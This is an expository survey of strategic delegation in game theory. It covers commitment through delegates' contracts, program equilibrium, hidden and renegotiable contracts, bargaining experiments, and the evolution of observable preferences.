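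Delegates may also contribute too little for reasons unrelated to how voters choose them. Iris and colleagues (2015) had teams contribute towards a threshold they had to reach to avoid losses. Delegation reduced contributions slightly, and messages from teammates reduced them further, even though the messages did not directly affect anyone's earnings. Delegates tended to follow whichever of their two teammates suggested the lower contribution. A country's weak offer in climate talks could likewise reflect pressure from the citizens least willing to contribute.

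Evidence from real politics is much weaker. Harstad notes that observers usually consider the Council of the European Union more attached to the status quo than the European Parliament. His theory predicts this, since the Council typically requires unanimity or a large majority, while the Parliament requires only a simple majority. But Council members are national ministers, who might differ from members of the Parliament for many other reasons. Harstad also points out that a minister chosen for his stance in international talks makes decisions at home too, so an extreme choice also makes the country's domestic policy worse.

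Arvaniti and Habla suggest that Donald Trump's nominations of a coal lobbyist and an official who had called carbon dioxide the "gas of life" to environmental posts could be read as a commitment. He could equally have chosen them because he shared their views. Strategic delegation requires the delegate to care less about the climate than the person who appointed him, and we can't tell that from a nomination alone. Elections are even harder to interpret, because people vote for a politician for many reasons and few voters may be thinking about a treaty.

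## Contracts that make cooperation an equilibrium

Delegation can trap principals in a prisoner's dilemma, as it does voters who send reluctant negotiators and owners who pay for extra sales, but it can also get them out of one. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) show in *Observable Contracts* that when delegates' contracts are common knowledge, every Pareto-optimal outcome of the original game can become the unique subgame-perfect equilibrium of the delegation game. An outcome is *Pareto-optimal* if no alternative makes one player better off without making another worse off. Their example is two firms that compete on quantity, the same setting in which sales bonuses left both owners poorer.

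### Paying a delegate when its principal does well

Suppose two principals face this prisoner's dilemma and each appoints a delegate.

| | Other side cooperates | Other side defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the principals play in person, both defect and get 1. Suppose each instead appoints a delegate who earns a fee only if the principal gets at least 3. If both delegates cooperate, each principal gets 3 and both delegates earn their fees. A delegate who defects while the other cooperates gets 4 for its principal and earns the same fee. If the other delegate defects, the principal gets 0 or 1, so its delegate earns nothing whatever it does. Each delegate's fee therefore depends only on what the other delegate does. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, but only a weak one, because a delegate who defects neither gains nor loses.

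The outcome then depends on how delegates choose when they are indifferent. If they do what is best for their principals, both defect and neither earns a fee. The contracts work only if delegates cooperate when they will earn the fee either way and defect when they cannot earn it. If delegates did not defect in the second case, a principal could collect 4 by appointing someone who always defects.

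Merzoni (2008), in *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate*, describes the contracts of Fershtman and colleagues as target schemes of this general kind, in which a delegate's pay stops rising once the principal's payoff reaches its level in the best joint outcome. He objects that the result would fail if delegates also had to exert effort that their principals could not observe, because delegates earn the same for a wide range of actions. In the example, both delegates would defect if cooperating took slightly more effort than defecting.

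A contract that pays the delegate for matching the other delegate's action does not have this weakness. Against a cooperator, the delegate earns the fee only by cooperating, so mutual cooperation is a *strict* equilibrium, one in which anyone who deviates alone does worse. A principal who switched to a delegate that always defects would cause the other delegate to defect too, and get 1 instead of 3. But mutual defection is also a strict equilibrium between the two delegates, since each then earns its fee by defecting. If each delegate expects the other to defect, both will defect, and the principals will get 1 each and still have to pay the fees.

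### Why these contracts don't start a race

The sales race happens because managers cut output when the rival expands. Contracts that depend on what the rival does or earns can make a manager expand too.

In Polo and Tedeschi's analysis of the quantity game, each owner takes the rival manager's contract as given and, in equilibrium, picks the most profitable point on that manager's best-reply line. A sales contract can shift the line but can't change its slope, so only one pair of outputs is optimal for both owners. If pay also depends on the rival's profit, the owner can choose the slope as well, and many more pairs become equilibria.

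In the earlier example, where the price is 20 minus total output and each unit costs 5, suppose both managers' pay rises with

sales − 3.6 × cost − 2.5 × rival's profit

The high weight on cost discourages production. But the manager also earns more when the rival earns less, and the more the rival sells, the more each extra unit hurts it. The manager's best reply is therefore

q₁ = 1 + 0.75q₂

Each firm makes 4 units and each owner earns 28. If owner 1 had its manager make 5 units, firm 2 would make 4.75, the price would fall from 12 to 10.25, and owner 1 would earn only 26.25.

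Other weights in the same formula support other outcomes.

| Output of each firm | Rival's response to one more unit | Each owner earns |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Adds 0.75 | 28 |
| 5 | No change | 25 |
| 6 | Cuts 0.5 | 18 |
| 7 | Cuts 0.86 | 7 |

The third row shows the owners competing through sales bonuses. Both owners are worse off in the last row, yet neither can do better by changing only its own contract. Each faces a rival manager who gives way so readily that a less aggressive contract would leave the owner worse off still.

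Polo and Tedeschi prove that suitable contracts can support every *individually rational* outcome, meaning one that gives each principal at least what it could secure if the other side tried to minimize its payoff. Economists call this kind of result a *folk theorem*, after a similar result for repeated games with patient players. Polo and Tedeschi describe the theorem of Fershtman and colleagues as narrower, because it covers only efficient outcomes and assumes separable utility, which means that the value of money does not depend on the actions taken. Their own theorem is more general but predicts much less, because it allows both efficient and inefficient outcomes. They say that multiple equilibria are endemic in delegation games, and that the models of Fershtman and Judd and of Sklivas have a single equilibrium because they strongly restrict the contracts owners may write.

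### Contracts that depend on other contracts

A delegate can also respond to the other delegate's contract or type, without waiting to see its action. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, by Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, gives the example of a divorcing couple in a prisoner's dilemma. Each can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. The lawyers know each other's types.

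With the payoffs above, two flexible lawyers get their clients 3 each. A client who switches to a tough lawyer, or who turns up in person and defects, makes the other lawyer aggressive and gets 1. Hiring a flexible lawyer is at least as good as the alternatives, whatever the other spouse does. This improves on the matching contracts, because neither spouse needs to trust the other to choose well. Two tough lawyers are still an equilibrium, since neither spouse would gain by switching alone, but a spouse who saw any chance of facing a flexible lawyer would hire a flexible lawyer too.

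The lawyers respond to types because commitments that respond to actions can be impossible to satisfy together. If one player commits to matching the other's action and the other commits to doing the opposite, no pair of actions satisfies both. Kalai and colleagues find the same problem in advertising. Suppose two shops each offer a television for $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. Each price would have to be $50 below the other. Both shops can keep their promises if each promise refers to the price printed in the other shop's advertisement, and both then charge $450.

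Legal contracts can refer to each other in a similar way. Wärneryd (2014), in *Observable Strategies, Commitments, and Contracts*, describes work by Michael Peters and Balázs Szentes in which a contract can depend on the code numbers of other contracts. Szentes (2013), in *Contractible Contracts in Common Agency Problems*, likewise lets principals condition their contracts on those of other principals, provided that everyone can write the contracts in a formal language. A contract's text is fixed before anyone works out what it requires, so another contract can refer to that text without anyone first having to settle what both sides will do.

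In *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design*, Celik and Peters use a simpler arrangement. The players' reciprocal contracts bring about a cooperative action if they all agree. Otherwise they are void and everyone is free to act. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player would sign such a contract knowing that no player could be left cooperating alone.

Contracts of this kind also deal with Merzoni's objection about effort. Katz (2006), in *Observable Contracts as Commitments*, proves a folk theorem for contracts that depend on one another even when principals cannot observe what their delegates do. He also gives an example in which such contracts support outcomes that independent contracts cannot.

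### Taking turns in a game played once

Some games have no single pair of actions that suits both players. Kalai and colleagues consider two firms deciding whether to enter a market. A firm that enters alone earns 10, two entrants earn 1 each, and a firm that stays out earns nothing. Both enter, although they would do better by taking turns. They can't take turns if they play only once, but a fair lottery over who enters would give each an average of 5.

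The firms must run the lottery without a referee. Kalai and colleagues propose that each firm submit a joint plan, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the plans are identical, a device adds the two numbers and drops any whole part. The plan might be that firm 1 enters if the result is below 0.5 and firm 2 enters otherwise. As long as one firm picks its number at random, the result is random too, so the other firm can't change the odds. If the plans differ, both firms use their fallback, which is to enter. A firm that submits a different plan therefore gets at most 1.

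This construction works for any two-player game with finitely many actions. Kalai and colleagues prove that every individually rational outcome, including lotteries, can be an equilibrium when the players choose such commitment devices. Joining is voluntary, since either player can ignore the devices and play the original game. Whoever builds the devices needs to know which actions are available, but not how much the players value the outcomes.

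However, the players have to submit exactly the same plan. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that this takes substantial coordination, and that without it the players get the fallback. Under the theorem, neither player has to fear that the other will break an agreement, but their interests still conflict over which agreement to choose. For example, a lottery that lets firm 1 enter 80 per cent of the time is also an equilibrium, and it gives firm 1 an average of 8 and firm 2 an average of 2.

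Their proof is also limited to two players who know each other's payoffs. With three or more players, the outcome depends on who can see which commitments and whether some players can secretly coordinate to punish another.

### Programs that read each other

In Moshe Tennenholtz's *program equilibrium*, from 2004, each player delegates to a computer program, which reads the other players' programs and then chooses an action or a probability for each action. In the prisoner's dilemma, a program could cooperate if the other program's text is identical to its own and defect otherwise. If both players submit this program, each gets 3. If one player submits a different program, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1.

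Tennenholtz proved that programs can support any individually rational payoffs that the players could reach by randomising independently. Kalai and colleagues point out that in the entry game this falls short of the joint lottery, which gives each firm 5. If each firm instead enters independently with probability p, its average payoff is 10p − 9p². This is highest at p = 5/9, where it is only about 2.78, because sometimes both firms enter and sometimes neither does. Tennenholtz's result does not reach 5 each because his players do not randomise over which program to submit. Kalai and colleagues let players randomise over commitments, which is how the firms choose their lottery numbers.

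Comparing texts is also a fragile way to recognise a cooperator. Two programs that behave identically but differ by one character would defect against each other. A program could instead simulate the other program and respond to what it does. Two programs that always simulate each other would never finish, but they can avoid this by sometimes stopping at random. For example, a program might cooperate without simulating 5 per cent of the time, and otherwise run the other program and copy the result. Two copies of this program always cooperate, because the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that cooperates without simulating. A player who submitted a program that always defects would average 1.15 against this program, less than the 3 from mutual cooperation.

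*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) studies which outcomes such programs can support. When two programs randomise independently, its conditions for equilibrium cover outcomes that give both players strictly more than they could secure against a hostile opponent and that are efficient in a slightly stronger sense than Pareto optimality. Simulation therefore seems to support a wide range of cooperation without requiring the players to submit identical program text.

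### Is it enough to see the other side's strategy?

Two players who could see each other's strategies might seem able to cooperate. Each would cooperate if it saw that the other was a conditional cooperator, and defect otherwise. The philosopher David Gauthier argued along these lines that a rational person would develop a disposition to cooperate with others who have the same disposition, and would make that disposition public.

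Wärneryd finds a gap in this argument. A strategy must specify an action for every situation, so if players see each other's strategies, each strategy must specify a response to every strategy the other player might have. If there are two strategies to respond to, there are four ways of responding to them. If all four are available, there are 16 ways of responding to those, and so on. No list of strategies can be complete. For any list, consider a strategy that responds to each strategy on it by doing the opposite of what that strategy does against itself. If this new strategy were on the list, it would have to do the opposite of what it does against itself, which is impossible. Until someone specifies which strategies are available, there is no well-defined game in which conditional cooperation could be an equilibrium.

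One solution is to limit players to computer programs. Wärneryd instead allows every possible response but limits what players can see. Suppose each player sees only whether the other's strategy belongs to group A or group B. There are then four strategies: cooperate with everyone, with nobody, with group A only, or with group B only. If the A-only strategy is the sole member of group A, two players who use it both cooperate. This is an equilibrium because a player who switched strategies would be in group B, and the other would then defect. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium.

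Cooperation also depends on which strategies are grouped together. Suppose group A instead contains the A-only and B-only strategies, and group B contains the other two. A player facing an A-only opponent can now switch from A-only to B-only and defect without provoking a response, because the opponent still sees a member of group A. Mutual cooperation is no longer an equilibrium, even though the number of groups is the same.

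Wärneryd also shows that players don't have to recognise exact copies of themselves. If group A contains everyone who cooperates with group A, including those who cooperate with everybody, the strategy of cooperating only with A's members still supports cooperation. Players instead need to know how the other side would treat a cooperator. This requires less than complete transparency, but it is specific information that a delegate's general reputation or list of past clients may not reveal.

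### Open renegotiation and collusion

The contracts discussed so far bind the principals once they have signed. Merzoni lets the owners renegotiate, provided everyone knows the final contracts before the managers choose output. In his model, renegotiation helps the owners collude, even though it might seem to destroy the commitment.

In Merzoni's model, owners use ordinary contracts based on profit and sales. Suppose the owners in the quantity example choose the cartel contracts described earlier, under which each firm makes 3.75 units and each owner earns about 28.1. Each manager's basic salary is just high enough to keep him in the job at those outputs. If the contracts were final, owner 1 could switch to a very aggressive one and earn about 43.9. But firm 2's sales would collapse, and its manager would earn less than he could elsewhere. He would threaten to quit, both firms would renegotiate,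 and each owner would end up with the 18 that the sales race produces. Owner 1 can foresee this and doesn't switch. The threat of renegotiation is enough to sustain the cartel contracts even if the firms compete only once, whereas in the earlier example of collusion the same contracts held only if the owners were patient.

Merzoni's model has one round of renegotiation, which he treats as shorthand for a series of moves and countermoves. The result depends on neither owner being able to change a contract too late for the other firm to respond, since this would create the same opportunity as renegotiating in secret. Merzoni argues that open renegotiation is realistic because shareholders usually have to ratify chief executives' contracts and executives of rival firms often move in the same social circles.

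His model also has many equilibria. The firms could settle on any equal output between 3.75 and 6 units. He suggests that owners would choose the cartel outcome because it stands out as the only efficient outcome that treats them alike. This is plausible for identical firms but less so when costs differ, since several divisions of the profit might then seem equally fair.

"Cooperation" in these results means cooperation between the principals, and it may harm other people. Compared with the sales race, the cartel outcome raises the two owners' combined earnings by about 20 and costs their customers about 44. Szentes finds that when each agent contracts with only one principal, contracts that refer to one another allow principals to reach the monopoly outcome. A shop's promise to match any competitor's price sounds competitive but can have the same effect, because rivals know they will win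 no customers by charging less. Kalai and colleagues cite work from 1986 in which such promises make the monopoly price every seller's best choice whatever the others do.

Merzoni considers it unrealistic for competing firms to agree openly to cooperate, and the contracts in his model don't look like such an agreement. The manager's pay rises with profit, as it would in almost any company, so a regulator could easily overlook the contract's purpose. Merzoni therefore suggests that antitrust authorities examine delegation too.

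## When outsiders cannot see the contract

In Merzoni's model, open renegotiation helps the owners because everyone learns the final contracts. But most contracts between principals and delegates are private. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, argued that under certain conditions a contract that outsiders cannot observe cannot commit anyone, because the Nash equilibrium outcomes are the same with delegates as without them.

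### Why a hidden contract changes nothing

An outsider who cannot see a contract acts on the one it expects, so a principal who secretly writes a different contract does not change the outsider's behaviour. The principal therefore does best with a contract that makes the delegate play the principal's own best reply. The outsider anticipates this and plays its own best reply. Since both sides are playing best replies according to the principals' own preferences, the outcome is a Nash equilibrium of the game without delegates. Any Nash equilibrium of that game also remains an equilibrium when delegates play, because a principal can always hire someone who shares its aims.

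In the four-outcome game, if the outsider could not see which delegate the principal chose, the principal would hire someone who plays Top, the outsider would play Left, and the principal would get 2, the same as it would get by playing the game itself.

The sales race breaks down in the same way when contracts are secret. Suppose both owners have set α at 0.4, so each firm makes 6 units and each owner earns 18. Owner 1 can switch to paying on profit alone while firm 2 goes on making 6 units. Firm 1 then makes 4.5 units, the price rises from 8 to 9.5, and owner 1 earns 20.25. Owner 2 has the same incentive to switch, and the incentive disappears only when both owners pay on profit alone and earn 25 each.

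Katz's negative result holds only if everyone knows that some contract solves the ordinary problems of employing a delegate, and only if the principal and the delegate have the same preferences over income and effort. He thinks these conditions typically fail. When they do, terms that the principal includes only to motivate the delegate or to share risk can also commit the delegate, even though no outsider has read them.

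Suppose everyone in an industry knows that sales managers work hard only for a commission on revenue. A rival will expect the commission without seeing the contract, and the owner can't quietly drop it without losing the manager's effort. The manager is then credibly aggressive. The owner did not choose the commission for its effect on rivals and may not welcome that effect. If the firms compete on price, rivals who expect an aggressive manager will cut their own prices.

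### Hiring a tough negotiator in secret

Katz compared Nash equilibria, some of which rest on empty threats. When players move in turn, hidden delegation might therefore still shift play from the subgame-perfect equilibrium to another Nash equilibrium. Koçkesen and Ok study this possibility with the bargaining game described earlier, in which the proposer offers a split of $5 to $1 or $1 to $5 and a refusal leaves both sides with nothing. They assume that the proposer can see whether it faces a delegate but cannot see the delegate's contract.

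The responder can offer the delegate one of two contracts: a *tough* contract, which pays for refusing a low offer or accepting a high one, or a *weak* contract, which pays for accepting any offer. Suppose hiring costs the responder $1 in total. The proposer's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Tough contract | Weak contract |
|---|---|---|
| **Low offer** | 0, −1 | 5, 0 |
| **High offer** | 1, 4 | 1, 4 |

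As before, the responder gets $1 without a delegate, and $4 with a tough contract that the proposer can see.

When the contract is hidden, the proposer has to guess whether it is tough. If t is the probability that it is, a low offer is worth 5(1 − t) to the proposer on average and a high offer is worth 1. The high offer is better only if t is greater than 4/5.

This leads to two kinds of equilibrium. In one, the responder hires nobody and accepts the low offer. If the responder did hire a delegate, the proposer would see at least a 20 per cent chance that the contract was weak and would make the low offer at least three quarters of the time, so hiring would be a waste of money. In the other, the responder hires a delegate and makes the contract tough at least 80 per cent of the time. The proposer makes the high offer, and the responder gets $4.

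Hidden delegation can work here because the delegate never has to carry out the threat. Since the proposer makes the high offer, the responder does no worse under the tough contract than under the weak one, and so has no reason to secretly choose the weak one. Hidden delegation fails in the four-outcome game because the delegate does play Bottom, which lowers the principal's payoff by 1 every time, and a principal who could secretly avoid that loss would do so.

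Koçkesen and Ok generalise the example to games with finitely many moves in which players take turns and see every earlier move. If delegation is cheap enough, a hidden contract can give the principal any Nash equilibrium payoff above its subgame-perfect payoff, provided the outsider makes no empty threats. If the players move simultaneously and the game has only one Nash equilibrium, Katz's conclusion still holds.

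The order of moves therefore matters a great deal for firms. If firm 1 in the quantity example chose its output first, it would make 7.5 units, leaving owner 2 with a profit of about 14.1. Owner 2 could hire a manager whose contract rewards him for maximising profit if firm 1 makes 5 units or fewer, and for making 10 units if firm 1 makes more, which would push the price below cost. If firm 1 expects such a contract, it makes 5 units, firm 2 also makes 5, and owner 2 earns 25 before paying the manager. Koçkesen and Ok conclude that a firm that moves second has a reason to delegate even in secret, while the leader has none.

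In *Unobservable contracts as precommitments* (2007), Koçkesen finds that when both sides can delegate, hidden contracts can support any Nash equilibrium outcome that gives each principal more than it could secure against a hostile opponent. Some of these outcomes are better for both principals than the subgame-perfect one, so they can use hidden contracts to cooperate as well as to gain an advantage.

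### What the proposer can infer from the hiring

Koçkesen and Ok also argue that the equilibrium in which the responder hires no delegate is unreasonable. A responder who pays for a delegate, signs a weak contract and receives the low offer ends up with nothing, instead of the $1 from playing in person. A proposer who unexpectedly meets a delegate should therefore conclude that the contract is tough and make the high offer. The responder can foresee this, and so hires a delegate.

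Game theorists call this reasoning *forward induction*, which means treating a player's past choice as a clue to what the player plans to do. The proposer could instead treat the unexpected hiring as a mistake and learn nothing about the contract from it. Koçkesen and Ok reply that hiring takes time, effort and money, so people are unlikely to do it by accident. Their refinement of equilibrium requires forward induction, and under it a principal always delegates if delegation is cheap enough and could improve the principal's outcome.

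The table shows a weakness in the argument. The tough contract is never better for the responder than the weak one, and it is worse by $1 if the proposer makes the low offer. A cautious responder who thinks the proposer might make the low offer by mistake would sign the weak contract. Expecting this, the proposer would make the low offer on purpose, and nobody would hire a delegate. Many game theorists discard choices like the tough contract, which they call *weakly dominated*, and Koçkesen and Ok acknowledge that doing so would eliminate their preferred equilibrium.

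They answer that it survives if the proposer has any chance of seeing the contract. Suppose the chance is 5 per cent, and a proposer who sees nothing makes the high offer. A weak contract would then cost the responder $0.20 on average, because a proposer who saw it would make the low offer. This is a reasonable defence, but it implies that a completely hidden contract is a poor basis for commitment.

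The inference also depends on the proposer seeing no other reason to hire a delegate, and Koçkesen and Ok's model leaves out the ordinary reasons. If more than a fifth of the delegates whom proposers meet were hired for ordinary reasons and so have weak contracts, the low offer is still the proposer's best choice. Hiring a delegate is therefore a much clearer signal where people don't normally use one than in litigation, where almost everybody does.

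Experimental evidence on forward induction is mixed. Koçkesen and Ok cite a 1993 experiment by Cooper and colleagues in which one player could take a safe payoff of 2 or enter a contest that might yield 3 or 1. Entering makes sense only for someone aiming for 3, so by forward induction the other player should give way. The results only partly supported this reasoning.

### Outsiders who see the appointment some of the time

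Real contracts are often neither public nor completely secret. Suppose the outsider in the four-outcome game notices the appointment with probability p and otherwise plays Left. If the principal appoints the delegate who always plays Bottom, the principal gets 3 if the outsider notices and 1 if it doesn't, an average of 1 + 2p. Playing in person yields 2, so appointing the delegate is better only if p exceeds 1/2. If the delegate costs 0.5, p has to exceed 3/4.

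An outsider that knows it sometimes misses appointments would not always play Left when it notices none. The threshold is still one half, but above it both sides randomise. When p is 3/4, the principal appoints the delegate two thirds of the time, and an outsider that has noticed no appointment plays Right a third of the time. The principal's average payoff is about 2.67, compared with 2 if the outsider never notices appointments and 3 if it always does.

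Delegation requires much less visibility when the principal can choose how far the delegate's aims differ from its own. In the quantity game, an owner who sets α at 0.4 gains 3 if the rival notices and loses 2.25 if the rival keeps making 5 units, so delegation is worthwhile only if the rival notices at least 43 per cent of the time. At α = 0.9, the owner gains about 0.78 if the rival notices and loses only 0.06 if it doesn't, so a probability of 8 per cent is enough. When outsiders see little, principals should therefore choose delegates whose aims differ only slightly from their own.

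### When reports may be wrong

Alternatively, an outsider may always receive a report of the principal's commitment, but the report is occasionally false. The first mover's advantage then disappears in the equilibrium that Bagwell considered. It largely survives in the mixed equilibrium that van Damme and Hurkens emphasised, because the outsider is never quite certain of the commitment in that equilibrium and so still takes reports into account.

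Suppose one report in ten is wrong in the four-outcome game. In the mixed equilibrium, the principal commits to Bottom about 82 per cent of the time. The outsider plays Right whenever the report is "Bottom", and also 37.5 per cent of the time when it is "Top", since that report may be an error. The principal gets about 2.88 on average, almost as much as the 3 it would get if the outsider could see the commitment perfectly. With one wrong report in a hundred, it gets about 2.99. In Bagwell's equilibrium, it gets only 2 at either error rate.

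*Perfect versus imperfect observability* tested which of these outcomes people reach. The first mover's payoffs were 1.6 times the principal's payoffs in the four-outcome game. Each of three groups had 20 first movers and 20 second movers, who played five rounds and never met the same opponent twice.

| Wrong reports | First movers who committed, round 1 | First movers who committed, round 5 |
|---|---|---|
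| None | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1 per cent | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10 per cent | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

With 10 per cent noise, most first movers at first played as Bagwell's result predicts, but with experience they learned that they did better by committing. Outcomes with 1 per cent noise were closer to the first mover's preferred outcome than those with no noise. The experimenters suspect that the players without noise got bored with the simple game and tried something different.

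Theoretical models of learning are less favourable to commitment. Schlag and Oechssler (2001), in *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage?*, applied a wide variety of learning and evolutionary processes to Bagwell's example, and almost all of them allowed the outcome in which the first mover has no advantage. The experiment lasted only five rounds, so play might have drifted to that outcome if it had continued. But a principal usually appoints a delegate for one negotiation or a few years, so the early rounds are probably more informative than the long run.

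Outsiders may also choose not to look at the contract. Morgan and Vardy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, show that in many standard games even a small cost of observing the leader's action eliminates the value of commitment. If an outsider is confident that the principal has committed to Bottom, it will not check even at a cost of 0.01, and the principal can then play Top without being detected. A contract in a public filing may therefore fail to commit the principal if rivals have to spend time finding and reading it.

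### Changing the contract in secret

A principal can also show outsiders one contract and later replace it with another. Koçkesen and Ok conclude that delegation has no power to commit if the principal and the delegate have the same information and can renegotiate without cost, whether or not outsiders saw the original contract. In the bargaining game, a delegate with a tough contract would reject a low offer and lose the responder's $1. The responder and the delegate can instead agree that the delegate will accept the offer and that they will share the dollar. A proposer who expects this makes the low offer. The threat to reject remains credible only if renegotiating costs at least $1.

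Bernard Caillaud, Bruno Jullien and Pierre Picard asked in 1995 whether a publicly announced contract has any value when the parties can secretly replace it. *Delegation with Incomplete and Renegotiable Contracts* (Gerratana and Koçkesen, 2008) describes their model, in which two principals each announce a contract and can then renegotiate it in private. Each delegate next learns something that affects the payoffs and may quit. Those who stay choose their actions simultaneously. The announcement can still matter, depending on whether the actions are strategic substitutes or complements and on whether each side's action helps or hurts the other. This may be partly because a delegate can reject any secret replacement that would leave him worse off than the announced contract.

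Gerratana and Koçkesen study a different obstacle to renegotiation. The principal sees what the delegate did but not what the outsider did. In their smaller bargaining game, an accepted low offer gives the proposer 2 and the responder 1, an accepted high offer gives the proposer 1 and the responder 2, and a refusal gives both nothing. The delegate collects the responder's share and owes the responder 2 if the delegate accepts an offer, or 0.5 if the delegate refuses.

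If the offer is low, the delegate refuses it, because accepting would leave him with 1 − 2 = −1 and refusing leaves him with −0.5. If the offer is high, he accepts and breaks even. A proposer that correctly expects these terms therefore makes the high offer, even if it never sees the contract.

After a low offer, the responder and the delegate could both gain by renegotiating. The delegate could propose to accept the offer, keep 0.25 and hand over 0.75, which is more than the 0.5 the responder is due after a refusal. But the responder can't see the offer, and the delegate may have received the high one and be trying to keep most of it. The responder would then be giving up the 2 that the contract guarantees. A suspicious responder therefore refuses to take less than 2, so the delegate cannot renegotiate the contract and the threat to refuse a low offer remains credible. The delegate's private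 information, normally a problem for the principal, protects the commitment here.

This protection does not work in every game. Gerratana and Koçkesen compare the bargaining game with one in which two players want to coordinate but disagree about how. The outsider chooses L or R, and then the delegate chooses l or r. L-l gives the outsider 2 and the principal 1, R-r gives the outsider 1 and the principal 2, and any mismatch gives both nothing. The principal wants a delegate who will choose r whatever the outsider does, so that the outsider chooses R. To make the delegate choose r even after L, the contract must make him pay the principal 2 for r and at least 3 for l.

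If the outsider nevertheless chooses L, the delegate can offer the principal a flat 2.5 to replace the old terms. The principal expected the delegate to choose r and pay 2 in any case, so it gains from the new contract whatever the outsider did and has no reason to be suspicious. The delegate then chooses l and loses 1.5 instead of 2. The outsider can foresee this, so it chooses L and the commitment fails.

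The principal's private information can have a similar effect. In a 1988 model by Mathias Dewatripont, which Gerratana and Koçkesen also describe, a firm signs a public contract with its union to keep out a competitor. After the competitor decides whether to enter, the union can propose a new contract, but by then the firm knows something about its own payoffs that the union does not. The two may therefore fail to agree on a change, so the original contract can deter entry.

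In both models the commitment depends on distrust between the principal and the delegate. They can agree on secret changes to the contract more easily if the principal monitors the delegate closely or hires a trusted friend. A government that can quickly dismiss its central banker has a simpler way to control the bank.

### Delegated bargaining in the laboratory

Fershtman and Kalai (1997), in *Unobserved Delegation*, had already shown that hidden delegation can affect the outcome of a simple *ultimatum game* (take-it-or-leave-it bargaining, as in the examples above). They distinguish between giving the delegate a pay scheme and giving direct instructions. Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *Strategic Delegation*, then ran an experiment in which people played an ultimatum game with a delegate for either the proposer or the responder.

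Responders whose delegation was unobserved got a smaller share than responders who played in person. Proposers thought delegates would be more willing to accept tough offers, so they made them tougher offers. In Koçkesen and Ok's terms, proposers put too much probability on the weak contract. Their belief seems natural, since a person may refuse an insulting offer out of pride, while a hired delegate has less pride at stake and may simply want to close the deal. Hiring a delegate could therefore make a responder look less tough.

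The result counts against the idea that outsiders will read the hiring as a sign of toughness, but does not refute that idea. Koçkesen and Ok point out that the contracts differed from those in their model and that the responder could not choose to play in person. Proposers therefore had no reason to ask why the responder had hired a delegate. A proper test would give responders that choice and make them pay for the delegate.

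Fershtman and Gneezy also found that proposers got a larger share when they used a delegate, whether they had to use one or chose to. Strategic delegation does not explain this, because a proposer does not need a commitment. Perhaps responders are less inclined to punish an unfair offer when a delegate made it. If so, some of the benefit that real principals get from negotiators may not depend on the negotiators' aims.

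That benefit also gives principals a reason to pretend that they have delegated. In *Lying about Delegation* (2015), proposers in an ultimatum game could hand the decision to a third party and tell the responder whether they had done so, but the responder could not check. A significant number made the offer themselves and blamed the third party. Koçkesen and Ok's signalling argument fails in such a setting because a proposer can claim to have a delegate without paying for one.

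## Preferences that spread because others can see them

Proposers in Fershtman and Gneezy's experiment seemed to think that a hired delegate would accept an offer that a proud person would refuse. Pride can therefore commit a responder much as a delegate's contract does, without anyone having to appoint an agent. If proud people do better in bargaining than others, and people who do well have more children or more imitators, pride will become more common.

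Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari turned this idea into a formal method in 1992. In an *indirect evolutionary* model, people meet at random and act on their own preferences, which may differ from their material payoffs. Those payoffs determine which preferences spread. Gamba (2011), in *On the Evolution of Preferences*, describes how people quickly adjust their behaviour to the preferences around them until play settles into an equilibrium, after which the mix of preferences in the population changes slowly. A person's preferences take the delegate's role and the person's material payoff replaces the principal's, though there is no principal in the usual sense.

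### A responder too proud to accept

In the bargaining game described earlier, a proposer offers the responder either $1 or $5 out of $6, and both get nothing if the responder refuses. Suppose some people care only about money, while others find the low offer so insulting that they would rather have nothing. A responder who cares only about money accepts the low offer and gets $1. Proposers who can recognise a proud responder make the high offer, so that responder gets $5 without having to refuse anything.

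If everyone proposes half the time and responds half the time, proud people earn $4 more as responders and the same as proposers. They average $2 more per game than others, however common they are, so pride spreads until everybody has it. But pride doesn't make the population richer. When nobody is proud, people get $5 as proposers and $1 as responders, an average of $3. When everybody is proud, they get $1 as proposers and $5 as responders, which is also an average of $3.

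Pride is much less useful when proposers can't see it. As long as fewer than four fifths of people are proud, a proposer who can't tell who is proud earns most on average by making the low offer. Proud responders refuse it and get nothing, while the others get $1, so pride dies out. If proposers sometimes notice pride, a rare proud responder gets $5 when they do and nothing when they don't, and so earns more on average than the others only if proposers notice more than one time in five.

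Gamba reports that Güth and Yaari explained the evolution of altruistic and reciprocal preferences by this kind of commitment effect, which arises because others can observe the preferences. In *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives*, Güth (1995) applied the method to people who answer harm with harm. He argued that mutants with an incentive to retaliate can have more reproductive success, even though retaliation cannot undo the damage.

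### Visible and hidden preferences

Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya published the best-known general results in 2007. Roughly, they call an outcome stable if no small group with different preferences can enter the population and do better than the people already there. If people can see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, which here means giving the two players the highest combined material payoff. If preferences are hidden, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the game with material payoffs.

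The prisoner's dilemma used earlier illustrates both results. Two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and when a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose everybody defects, and a few newcomers arrive who feel guilty about exploiting a cooperator. They feel the guilt as a loss of 2, so they value exploitation at only 4 − 2 = 2, less than the 3 they get from mutual cooperation. They still prefer to defect against a defector.

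If preferences are visible, two newcomers who meet can recognise each other and cooperate. They get 3 from each other and 1 from everybody else, so if they make up a tenth of the population, they average 1.2 while the defectors average 1. A similar argument works against any inefficient outcome. Newcomers treat the existing members just as those members treat each other, so they lose nothing by meeting them, and they do better among themselves. Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, trace this "secret handshake" to Arthur Robson's 1990 work.

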